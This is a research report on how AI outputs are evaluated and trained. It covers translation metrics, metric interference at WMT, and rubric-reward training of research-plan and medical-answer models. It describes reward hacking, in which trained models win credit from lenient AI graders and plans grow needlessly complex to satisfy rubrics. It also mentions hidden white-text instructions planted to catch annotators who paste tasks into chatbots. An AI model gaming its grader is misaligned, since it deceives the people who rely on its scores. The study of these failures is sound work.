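The Google researchers applied MQM to ten translations of WMT's 2020 test texts from English to German and ten from Chinese to English. People wrote two or three of each ten, and programs produced the rest. Six professional translators per language pair shared the work, and three of them annotated each segment. Google also bought simple ratings from 0 to 6 from crowd workers and, separately, from a different group of six professionals.

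WMT had already ranked most of these translations. For Chinese-English, it used 115 crowd workers, who compared each translation with a human reference and so didn't need to read Chinese. They scored only one human translation and ranked it last, behind eight programs. The professionals ranked both human translations above every program, with 3.4 and 3.6 points per segment (lower is better) against 5.0 for the best program.

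The table shows how many pairs of versions each set of plain ratings ranked in the same order as MQM. The counts are calculated here from the published scores. Guessing would match MQM on about half of the pairs.

| Source of the plain ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own raters | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers hired by Google | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
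| Professionals | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

The professionals' plain ratings gave nearly the same ranking as MQM, so on these texts, who did the rating mattered more than whether they marked errors. The crowd did badly on Chinese but not on German, where it beat WMT's own raters, a mix of researchers and translators. The German result may be partly luck, since the crowd's average ratings all fell between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

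The comparison is also a little unfair to the cheaper raters, because the professionals gave three ratings per segment, while Google's crowd workers gave one and WMT had fewer than one. Some of the shortfall is therefore random error.

One of the German versions also points to a shared error. Linguists made it by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten and the crowd ranked it fifth, but the professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. The preference isn't confined to crowds, though, because WMT's raters included translators.

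Freitag and colleagues also tested automatic metrics, software that scores translations. Most of them followed the MQM ranking more closely than WMT's human scores did. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the same order as MQM minus the share ranked in the opposite order. The metrics averaged 0.64 on German and 0.44 on Chinese when they ranked only translation programs, but 0.12 and 0.16 when human translations were included. These 2020 metrics often failed to rank the better human translations above the programs' output, which is a serious weakness in a metric used as a reward.

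### Marking errors before giving a score

MQM needs trained annotators, who are expensive and, for many languages, hard to find. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler procedure (ESA). Annotators mark each error as major or minor without naming its type, then score the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible.

One of their examples starts from the sentence "I've entered the burrata dimension." The program translated it as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben", but "eingeben" means to enter something by typing it. The correct verb, "eintreten", also takes a different auxiliary ("bin" instead of "habe"), so the annotator marked two spans for a single confusion. An MQM-style count would deduct points for both, 2 in total if they were minor and 10 if they were major. The annotator could see that it was one mistake and gave the sentence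 70 out of 100. A gardening sentence that mistranslated chard as lard and collards as cabbages got 17.

The test covered 12 programs and one human translation from English into German, all from WMT's 2023 evaluation. Kocmi and colleagues used an existing ranking by an independent team of MQM annotators as the reference. ESA and a repeat scoring by trained MQM annotators each put 74 of the 78 possible pairs (94.9%) in the same order as the reference. WMT's plain scores agreed with the reference much less often and placed the human translation in the second group, whereas the reference had it clearly first.

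The ESA raters were professionals rather than crowd workers. Eight bilingual annotators did the first round and ten translators did a second, all of them native German speakers paid a commercial translator's wage. The MQM annotators earned twice as much per hour and took a median of 49 seconds per paragraph, compared with 34 for ESA, so an ESA judgment cost roughly a third as much. The saving came from using less specialized professionals, and the study doesn't show that Mechanical Turk workers could do the same. It also doesn't isolate the effect of marking errors, because the plain scores came from other raters in an earlier campaign.

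The rankings matched even though the annotators missed most of the errors. In the first round they marked 0.45 errors per segment, while the reference team marked 3.37. Annotators found 29% of the reference team's errors with ESA and 32% in the MQM repeat. Missed errors have little effect on a ranking if every system benefits from them about equally.

The final score also reflected some errors that annotators hadn't marked. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. The ESA annotators marked the random words in 56% of cases, compared with 76% for the MQM annotators. But they scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time, compared with 78% under MQM.

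Ranking is a less demanding goal than finding every error, however. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled translators go over texts that WMT's annotators had already marked using ESA. The translators found 90% of the errors the annotators had marked, but the annotators had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. Someone deciding whether a translation is fit to publish needs to know about the 79% that the annotators missed.

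Showing annotators several translations at once makes their work faster and more consistent. A second translation can expose an error that a reader would otherwise miss, much as running the code does on BigCodeArena. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professionals annotate English-Japanese translations one, two, three or four at a time. With three at a time, the time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. Weak translations scored lower when shown beside a strong one, but the effect was very small.

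### TranslateGemma, trained on automatic raters

Translation can also show whether gains from AI rewards hold up under professional review. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's translation researchers turned Gemma 3, a family of general-purpose open models, into translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. Google had its Gemini 2.5 Flash model generate 128 translations of each source text, then used an automatic metric, MetricX, to help pick the best as training examples. It added human translations for languages with less data.

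Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward that combined five automatic raters:

- MetricX, which predicts an MQM-style score from 0 to 25 without a reference translation. Google used 5 minus that score, so a predicted 1.2 became a reward of 3.8.
- AutoMQM, a version of Gemma trained on professionals' MQM annotations from WMT's 2020 to 2023 evaluations to mark errors itself.
- A judge model that marked phrases a native speaker wouldn't write.
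- chrF, which counts the sequences of letters shared with a reference translation, in this case one written by Gemini.
- A general reward model for other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions.

Two of these raters mark particular words, so the training could penalize those words specifically. Each token received the reward for the entire translation, and tokens in a marked span also received the penalty for that span. AutoMQM in effect let Google reuse expert judgments it had paid for only once.

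Automatic scores improved for every model size. On WMT24++, a test set that covers 55 language pairs, the 27B model's average MetricX score fell from 4.04 to 3.09 (lower is better), with improvements on every pair. Its score on COMET22, a metric not used as a reward, rose from 83.1 to 84.4.

Professional translators then used MQM to compare the finished models with the original Gemma 3 on ten language pairs from WMT's 2025 texts. The same rater scored every version of a document, so a strict rater couldn't put one model at a disadvantage.

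| Language pair | Gemma 3, 27B | TranslateGemma, 27B | TranslateGemma, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English to Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English to Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
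| Czech to German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

The 27B model was better on seven pairs, about equal on the two into German, and worse on Japanese to English. Google traced the Japanese loss to mistranslated names, and found fewer errors of other kinds in that pair. A sentence with a wrong name can still read fluently, so an automatic rater might miss the error.

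So most of the gain was real, but it was smaller than the metric indicated. Averaged over the ten language pairs, the MQM score fell by 9%, from 6.4 to 5.9, while MetricX fell by 24% over its 55 pairs. The two tests used different texts and languages, which could account for part of the gap. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, describes WMT24++ as much easier than WMT's 2026 texts and mostly solved by the top systems. For English to German, MetricX improved from 1.63 to 1.19 on the easier test, but the professionals saw no improvement on the harder one.

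The automatic scores were more misleading about the smaller model. The 12B TranslateGemma scored better than the 27B Gemma 3 on both MetricX (3.60 against 4.04, where lower is better) and COMET22 (83.5 against 83.1). But the professionals rated the smaller model worse on seven of the ten language pairs, better on two and level on one. They didn't rate the original 12B model, so it is unclear how much the training improved it.

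The comparison also can't show how much of the 27B model's gain came from rewards, because Google had professionals compare the original Gemma 3 with the final model without rating the supervised baseline in between. All of the improvement could in principle have come from imitating Gemini, as Sharma and colleagues found with models that imitated GPT-4. But even the supervised stage depended on cheap feedback, because Google had used MetricX to help choose its examples.

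### Metric interference

MetricX had three jobs in that project. It selected training examples, supplied part of the reward and measured the result. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. Normally a metric M judges a source text x, a system's translation h(x) and a reference translation r:

quality estimate = M(x, h(x), r)

Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric M′, which may be M or a close relative:

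quality estimate = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

The interference is direct if the metric is used to pick among finished translations, and indirect if it influences the model's training. Pombal and colleagues demonstrated the direct kind by having a model generate 20 translations of each text and using a metric to select the one that best matched the others. The table gives some of their English-to-Chinese results. Higher scores are better for every metric except MetricX, where lower is better.

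| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary output | 87.2 | 72.9 | 1.40 | 43.2 |
| By COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 1.30 | 39.8 |
| By BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 1.29 | 38.9 |

Each metric was biased towards the translations selected with it. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a lead of one COMET point should mean people prefer the better system more than 90% of the time. They think that figure is too high here, because the translations were selected using COMET. They found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT's 2024 evaluation.

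Optimizing one metric and evaluating with another is only a partial safeguard, because many metrics have similar designs and learned from similar data, so they share errors. MetricX scores improved when either COMET or BLEURT was used to choose translations, while scores on chrF, which only counts matching letters, got worse. chrF is crude and can penalize a good translation for using different words, so the drop doesn't prove that quality fell. Still, TranslateGemma's favorable COMET22 scores are weaker evidence of quality than they seem.

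Indirect interference appears to be milder. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples, selected either at random or with one of three metrics. Each metric tended to favour the model trained on the examples it had selected, but nearly all the metrics scored all three of these models above the one trained on random examples. The study didn't test reinforcement learning, which optimises a model for a metric much more strongly than data selection does.

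They also propose a correction that predicts the compromised metric's score from the scores of several others. They learn this prediction from systems that no metric has influenced, and use it in place of the actual score for a system that the metric may have influenced. On WMT's 2024 data, the corrected scores ranked systems and individual translations more accurately than leading metrics did on most language pairs.

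### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

WMT's 2025 evaluation may have produced a large public example of interference. In August, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gave an automatic ranking and warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose their output. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) followed in November with human scores for 16 language pairs, most of them collected with ESA.

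Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking on 15 of the 16 language pairs. Human annotators found it statistically level with the best on only two, English to Italian and English to Korean. Its developers had trained it on rewards from xCOMET, a relative of COMET, and from GEMBA, which prompts a language model to judge translations. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of xCOMET and ran GEMBA with two other language models. Kocmi and colleagues think this overlap may explain the discrepancy, and they saw similar drops for other systems, some of which had also used metrics.

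Human annotators still rated Shy-hunyuan-MT highly. It came second on English to Chinese, Russian and Czech, and it won the category for smaller open models on ten language pairs. As with TranslateGemma, the metrics correctly identified a good system but did not accurately measure how good it was.

For one target language, Egyptian Arabic, the automatic ranking was wrong altogether. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first for translation from English, but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100. They gave GPT-4.1, which was far behind in the automatic ranking, 77.0. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and a metric that has no information about the target language probably wouldn't detect that.

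The automatic ranking ordered 91% of system pairs the same way as the human ranking for Icelandic, about 75% for Chinese and 40% for Egyptian Arabic. These percentages are this report's calculations from the published tables and exclude ties and human translations. Human scores ranged from 11 to 78 for Icelandic, but only from 71 to 88 for Chinese. A wide spread in quality makes a cheap ranking look more accurate, as it does with votes on chatbots.

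The human scores were also flawed. The annotators included professional translators, students and a screened crowd from the company Toloka. The correlation between annotators on the same texts was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese, even though professional translators and linguists annotated the Chinese texts. A researcher with translation experience reviewed the Serbian annotations and found invented words that annotators had missed and correct passages marked as errors. After she re-annotated 40 documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT stayed near the top, but two other systems turned out to have been overrated.

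Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared automatic raters with human scores in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. The strongest large language models were the best at telling which of two systems was better overall, ahead of the specialized metrics. On individual segments, they did worse than simple metrics that measure similarity to a human reference, which Lavie and colleagues call surprising and can't fully explain. Cohere's researchers concluded that xCOMET and MetricX, two specialized metrics, no longer track human judgment well, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge their own model.

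For its next evaluation, WMT (2026) stopped using automatic scores to choose which systems people would evaluate. It planned to have people assess every system except obviously bad ones, with several translations shown side by side.

In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), one judge model's ranking of the 2026 systems looked sensible, with GPT-5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom. But its treatment of the human entries has two possible explanations. The judge may score polished work above first drafts, or it may accept translations that stay close to the source, as corrected machine output does, and mark down the freer choices of people who translate from scratch. The second would be the same preference for literal translation that Freitag and colleagues suspected in crowd workers.

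Metrics can choose translations that are in the wrong language. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) needed reference translations for language pairs that had no human ones, so they generated up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents and combined two metrics to choose the best. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language, and all but nine were. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian.

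Kanojia and colleagues tried choosing the translation that best matched the other candidates, but 87 documents were still flagged, because several candidates could be in the same wrong language and match each other. When they added a penalty for failing the language check, no documents were flagged.

The metrics were also less reliable on good translations. Across all the candidates, their scores correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87, but mainly because they all separated usable translations from broken ones. Among the translations that people had rated best in 2025, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for a third metric, CometKiwi. Kanojia and colleagues therefore relied on MetricX for their final selection, and WMT's annotators scored the result without a human reference to compare it with. The result matched the strongest systems in the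 competition where the selection had kept a translation from one of the leading commercial models, but scored up to 17 points lower out of 100 where it hadn't.

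## Research plans trained on AI grading and judged by machine-learning experts

Research plans have no equivalent of the source text used to check a translation. The surest test is to carry out the plan, which can take months. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write better plans using only grades from AI. They then had machine-learning researchers judge the result.

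### Goals and rubrics from published papers

Training required thousands of research problems, each with a way to grade attempts at it. Goel and colleagues took both from papers accepted at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and picked out up to three new ideas. For each idea, it described the research problem, listed 15 things a good plan should include, and summarized the paper's own approach as a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut each list to ten items and helped select the best problem from each paper, which left 6,872 problems for training.

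No expert wrote or checked these rubrics before training, but they still draw on expert work because the papers record which steps turned out to matter.

One goal was to design a system that improves the documentation of software tools for the language models that use them. The existing documentation is incomplete and sometimes wrong. The system must revise it automatically, based on what happens when models use the tools. It must also work for many tools and keep up as they change. The first five rubric items mostly restate these requirements, but the other five go beyond them:

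- The system should learn by trial and error, as people do with a new tool.
- It should explore a wide variety of uses.
- It should stop revising once successive versions of the documentation are closely aligned.
- It should handle complex combinations of parameters and likely sources of error.
- The documentation should work for different language models.

### Why grading was easier than planning

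A frozen copy of the untrained model graded the plans. It had the rubric and the reference solution, which the planner did not see, so it could more easily recognize a good plan than write one. For example, the planner had to come up with a stopping rule for a system that keeps revising documentation, while the grader only had to check whether the plan included one.

Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) had tested this use of hidden information in *Graders should cheat*. Giving Gemini 1.5 Pro written rating guidelines raised its accuracy at predicting human preferences on a standard benchmark from 88.1% to 94.4%. Some of the guidelines came from rated examples in the same benchmark, which may have inflated the gain. On questions about images, a reference answer helped more than guidelines or a description of the image. Hidden information also reduced the grader's bias towards long answers,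 but not its bias towards its own answers.

In Goel and colleagues' experiment, showing the grader a reference solution improved the results of training only slightly. They used a smaller model with 4 billion parameters that graded its own plans, and measured progress with Claude's rubric scores. The untrained model satisfied 12.0% of rubric items. Training raised this to 20.0% when the grader had not seen the reference solution and 21.7% when it had.

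The grader also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. These required the plan to cover the whole item, explain how to do it, justify the approach, avoid overlooked flaws, avoid unnecessary cost, raise no ethical problems and stay consistent with the rest of the plan. An item counted as satisfied only if the grader found no violation. The reward was then:

reward = satisfied items / total items − penalty

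The penalty was 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required formatting, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies six of ten items scores 0.6, but an 800-word version of it scores −0.4. In early experiments without this limit, plans grew much longer, because a longer plan can address more items and judge models tend to score longer text higher.

The full gain required both the rubric and the general guidelines. When Qwen3-30B-A3B graded the plans, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 12.0% to 29.7% with both, to 20.9% with only the guidelines, and to 19.8% with only the rubric.

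The training algorithm, called GRPO, had the model write eight plans for each goal and compared their rewards:

advantage = (plan's reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the grader scores all eight plans 0.2 too high, the advantages don't change. A uniform preference for its own writing would cancel out too. But a grader that gives every plan full marks provides no signal, and models of this size tend to be lenient. Goel and colleagues therefore told the grader to list each plan's weaknesses before scoring it, which brought its grades closer to those of larger models.

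Training the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the reference solutions lowered its score from 12.0% to 3.4%, although the solutions themselves scored 24.1%. The model copied their style, down to the first word, but began to miss requirements stated in the goal. Sharma and colleagues had found that imitating a strong teacher could match preference training, but the teacher's answers here were vague summaries that left out important details.

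### Two plans for the documentation goal

The untrained model's plan was to log how language models use each tool, look for mismatches with the documentation, and have a model draft corrections. Claude Sonnet 4 marked four of the ten rubric items as satisfied, and GPT-5 Thinking marked two. One weakness was that the system only observed existing use, so it would collect no information about features that no model had tried.

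The trained model's plan added a program that generates requests, runs them on the tools and records the results. Both judges now gave credit for trial and error, and their total scores rose to six and five. Neither judge found an adequate stopping rule in either plan.

The new plan was also more elaborate, with a separate agent for each tool, a graph to transfer lessons between tools, and live tests comparing old and new documentation. Both judges doubted that this design could scale up cheaply. The plan ended with a paragraph about how well it met the requirements, although the prompt included an instruction not to praise the solution.

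### What the experts preferred

Twenty-five experts, ranging from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the original and trained models' plans for 100 goals drawn from papers not used in training. Three people familiar with the topic judged each pair, with 45 minutes allotted per judgment, for a total of 225 hours. They scored the plans before seeing the rubric, so they weren't simply applying the criteria used in training.

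During a pilot, the researchers caught one annotator using a language model. They then hid instructions in white text in the guidelines, so that if anyone pasted the task into a chatbot, its answer might contain a telltale phrase.

Experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of judgments (plus or minus 5.3 points). All three experts agreed on the better plan for 33 goals, and they favoured the trained model's plan for 31 of them. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. The experts also compared the plans on five criteria.

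| Criterion | Which plan was better? | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Meets the goal's requirements and constraints | 77.1% |
| Predicted outcomes | Would lead to better research results if followed exactly | 73.4% |
| Soundness | Investigates more thoroughly, with more robust experiments | 72.5% |
| Clarity | Makes it clearer what to do, how and why | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | Has fewer unnecessary steps and less needless complexity | 36.4% |

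The reward helps explain this pattern. Adding a step that satisfies another rubric item raises the reward as long as the plan stays under 750 words. The extra work counts against the plan only if the grader notices it's unnecessary, and this grader was poor at judging cost. More steps in the same space also leave less room to explain each one, which may be why clarity suffered.

Goel and colleagues point out that researchers can remove unnecessary steps themselves. That is easier for an experienced researcher than for a beginner, who may not know which steps matter. But the experts based their overall scores on how useful a plan would be to an average graduate student, and they still favoured the more complicated plans.

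After scoring the plans, the experts rated the rubrics and judged 84% of the items at least likely to be necessary for a good plan. The other items mostly rewarded the model for something a good plan could do differently or leave out.

### Stopping before the grades diverged

The frozen copy's grades kept rising throughout training. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4 scored the same plans, and its scores also rose until about step 120, when they began to diverge from the frozen copy's. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100, where Claude's validation score was highest.

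Stopping early didn't fix every problem, because an overall score can still be rising when one part of it is already getting worse. The frozen copy gave the plans better grades for cost and effort as training went on, while Claude gave them worse ones, and the experts found the step-100 plans less feasible than the originals.

Claude was also a questionable substitute for the experts. When asked which of two plans was better overall, it agreed with the expert majority on only 50.0% of goals (kappa 0.08), while GPT-5 Thinking agreed on 75.3% (kappa 0.44). Claude's judgments had guided the choice of both training method and stopping point, so using GPT-5 Thinking instead might have produced a better model.

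A judge with poor agreement can still help decide when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares a training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps and notes that a fixed bias in either can't cause their scores to diverge. If Claude always marks detailed plans down by the same amount, for instance, a growing gap must have another cause. But we can't tell from the gap which judge is right. The experts saw only the step-100 plans, so we don't know whether they would have preferred those from step 60 or step 160.

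The quality of the training grader affects how serious the problem becomes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on science questions with either a weak or a strong grader and checked the grades with a panel of three leading models. Among the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as satisfied, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 63% to 75% during training. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 19% and 28%. (Rubric training has also failed in medicine, as the next section describes.)

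Mahmoud and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B as a grader, though they did not train with it. It wrongly marked 31% of the science criteria as satisfied. This suggests Goel and colleagues had good reason to worry about leniency, but the figure may not apply to their grader, which had a reference solution and instructions to look for weaknesses first.

Developers of the strongest models have no stronger grader to use as a check. Goel and colleagues say that experts would have to take over that role. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning sign that requires no grader. They have the model answer questions with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric:

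gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]

The log probabilities are averages per token. The gap is normally negative, because seeing the rubric makes these answers more likely. It moves towards zero as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them, and when it stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning from the rubric. In all four training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training grader's score didn't reveal this peak, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

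### Weak agreement and a real average gain

Three judge models (GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) also compared the same pairs of plans as the experts. Their majority agreed with the experts' majority on 69.2% of goals, with a kappa of 0.297. Always choosing the trained model's plan would have matched 70% of the individual expert judgments. The panel was therefore of limited use for identifying the goals where the original plan was better.

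The ceiling set by agreement among the experts was probably low too. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model's plan on every goal, all three would have agreed on about 37 goals (0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37). They agreed on 33. Any ties would have lowered that count, so the experts may have agreed more than it suggests, and GPT-5 Thinking's kappa of 0.44 indicates that their majority verdicts weren't just noise. Still, two experts could easily disagree about which plan was better.

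The AI judges also applied the rubric more strictly than the experts did. Experts considered 73.8% of items satisfied in the original plans and 79.8% in the trained model's. On the full set of 685 test goals, Claude considered 23.2% and 30.2% satisfied, and GPT-5 Thinking considered 18.1% and 23.2% satisfied. Despite the large difference in levels, all three gains were between five and seven percentage points.

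An unreliable grader can still detect an average gain, much as Chatbot Arena can rank two models correctly from unreliable votes. Suppose a grader judges 65% of rubric items correctly, whether or not the plan satisfies them. If plans satisfy half of all items, the grader's kappa is 0.30. A plan that satisfies 60% of its items scores 53% on average (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35), and one that satisfies 50% scores 50%.

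The grader shrinks a real difference of ten points to three. With only ten items per plan, chance can easily reverse the order of two plans, but over 1,000 such pairs the average difference would be about four times its standard error. Training likewise combines grades from thousands of plans.

Averaging couldn't remove the grader's leniency towards unnecessary complexity, and the trained model's plans became more complex. The experts still preferred its plans overall, which shows that the useful part of the signal outweighed this error at step 100, but it might not have after longer training.

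### Other fields and later studies

The expert study covered only machine learning and tested training on a single base model. The conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok 4 Thinking, a much larger model from xAI, for 59.6% of goals. That comparison makes the result more impressive but doesn't show that the same training would improve a model that already writes strong plans.

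Goel and colleagues also trained models on medical papers and on preprints from eight fields, including physics and economics. They report relative gains of 12% to 22% across fields in rubric scores from the three judge models. Direct comparisons were less consistent. GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini preferred the trained models' plans for medicine and the preprints in 56% to 69% of comparisons, but Claude preferred them in only 29%. Claude agreed poorly with the machine-learning experts, which is a reason to give its judgments less weight, but no specialists judged the plans in these other fields.

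Nobody carried out any of the plans, even in machine learning, so the 73.4% preference on predicted outcomes is a forecast by experts. Experts can notice a missing control or an obvious flaw by reading a plan, but they can't reliably tell whether a new method will work.

The closest follow-up, *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), gives only partial support. It reports that rubric items sometimes repeat what the question already says, as in the first half of the documentation rubric. A judge model classified 31% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning set as inferable from the goal alone. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can earn reward on such items by paraphrasing the question. That is a real risk, although a good plan does have to meet the stated requirements, and the general guidelines require details on how it will do so.

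For their own training data, Wang and colleagues wrote each question from a paper's goal and background, and each reference answer from the paper's methods and experiments. This reduced the share of criteria that could be inferred from the question to 3.7%. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. As in the earlier study, a frozen copy of each model did the grading, except that the 4-billion-parameter model graded the smallest one.

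On Goel and colleagues' machine-learning test, this training barely helped when used alone. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20.3 to 20.8, and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 13.5 to 13.6. Goel and colleagues' own 4-billion-parameter model had risen from 12.0 to 21.7 when it graded itself. The difference suggests that the method is sensitive to details, but it isn't a failed replication, because the studies used different training goals, settings and judges.

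Results improved when Wang and colleagues added an earlier training stage that also relied on hidden information. In this stage, the model learns, without seeing the rubric, to match the next-token probabilities of a copy of itself that has the rubric in its prompt. With both stages, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 23.5. However, a judge model gave all of these scores, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison with human experts.

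## Medical answers trained with AI-written and physician-written rubrics

Machine-learning experts confirmed that training on AI grades had improved a model's research plans. Several groups have trained models to give medical answers in much the same way. Physicians wrote or corrected some of the rubrics and tested how well AI models apply them, but AI models judged the trained models' answers.

### How well AI graders apply physicians' criteria

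Most of these groups measure progress on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 healthcare conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, with positive points for what a good answer should do and negative points for faults. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against these criteria, and the score is the net points divided by the total positive points available. An answer that earns 12 of 20 positive points but has a fault worth −4 scores 40%.

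OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 against 60,896 physician labels on whether answers met 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on. The measure was balanced F1. For each label ("met" or "not met"), F1 combines precision, the share of the grader's uses of the label that are right, with recall, the share of the true cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Balanced F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A grader that flips a coin gets about 0.5 at best. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports scores of 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for the average physician. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report in *Health-SCORE* that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third of physicians.

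GPT-4.1 can therefore apply a physician's criterion about as well as another physician can. That doesn't show that the criteria together capture the quality of an answer, or that GPT-4.1 remains a reliable grader once a model has been trained against its grades.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that two graders with similar agreement with medical experts gave different results when used for training. On answers from older GPT-4 models, the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, had a balanced F1 of 0.76 against the experts, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, had 0.80. They then trained a model on medical questions with each grader, and the results resembled those of their science runs. The share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel of leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The HealthBench score of the model trained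 with the weaker grader peaked at 29% and then fell to 28%, while the other model's score reached 32% and stayed there.

### Physicians and users on the same medical answers

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from 103,575 requests with paired answers and preference labels, taken from Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3-Preference. GPT-5.1 picked out 7,034 medical requests, and three physicians relabelled each pair of answers. The physicians agreed with the original labels, which came mostly from ordinary users, on only 60% to 64% of pairs.

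The physicians also disagreed with one another (overall kappa 0.47). All three chose the same label on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed on about 70% (0.552 + 0.448/3). Users' agreement with physicians was therefore 6 to 10 percentage points lower than physicians' agreement with each other, a similar gap to the one in the Chatbot Arena check. Experts agreed with each other more often in that check, partly because it used lopsided match-ups.

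### Drafts, corrections and principles

GPT-5.1 then drafted 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using the two answers and the physicians' majority preference. One physician reviewed each draft and a second audited the changes, and they repeated this until they agreed. Three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round.

The project used 632 hours of work from 111 physicians at $24 an hour, about $15,000 in total. That is just over five minutes and $2.16 per question. If the hours include the three preference labels, as the description suggests, physicians spent about a minute on each judgment, so many of the corrections must have been quick.

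Lyu and colleagues distilled the corrected rubrics into 119 principles so that they wouldn't have to pay physicians for every new question. They sorted criteria by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task, then summarized the recurring patterns with physicians' help. One principle, for possible emergencies, is to use calm language and give ordered next steps, including when and where to seek care. GPT-5.1 classifies each new question, looks up the matching principles and turns them into criteria for that question.

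Lyu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 7,034 questions with each kind of rubric. A larger Qwen3 model graded the answers. Another run added 16,872 questions with rubrics based on the principles.

| Benchmark | Untrained | AI drafts | Physicians' rubrics | Principles | Principles, more questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
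| HealthBench | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 44.7 |
| Medical safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 87.2 |
| Medical language understanding | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 52.6 | 55.4 |
| Hard general requests | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 41.2 |
| Creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 51.0 | 61.3 |

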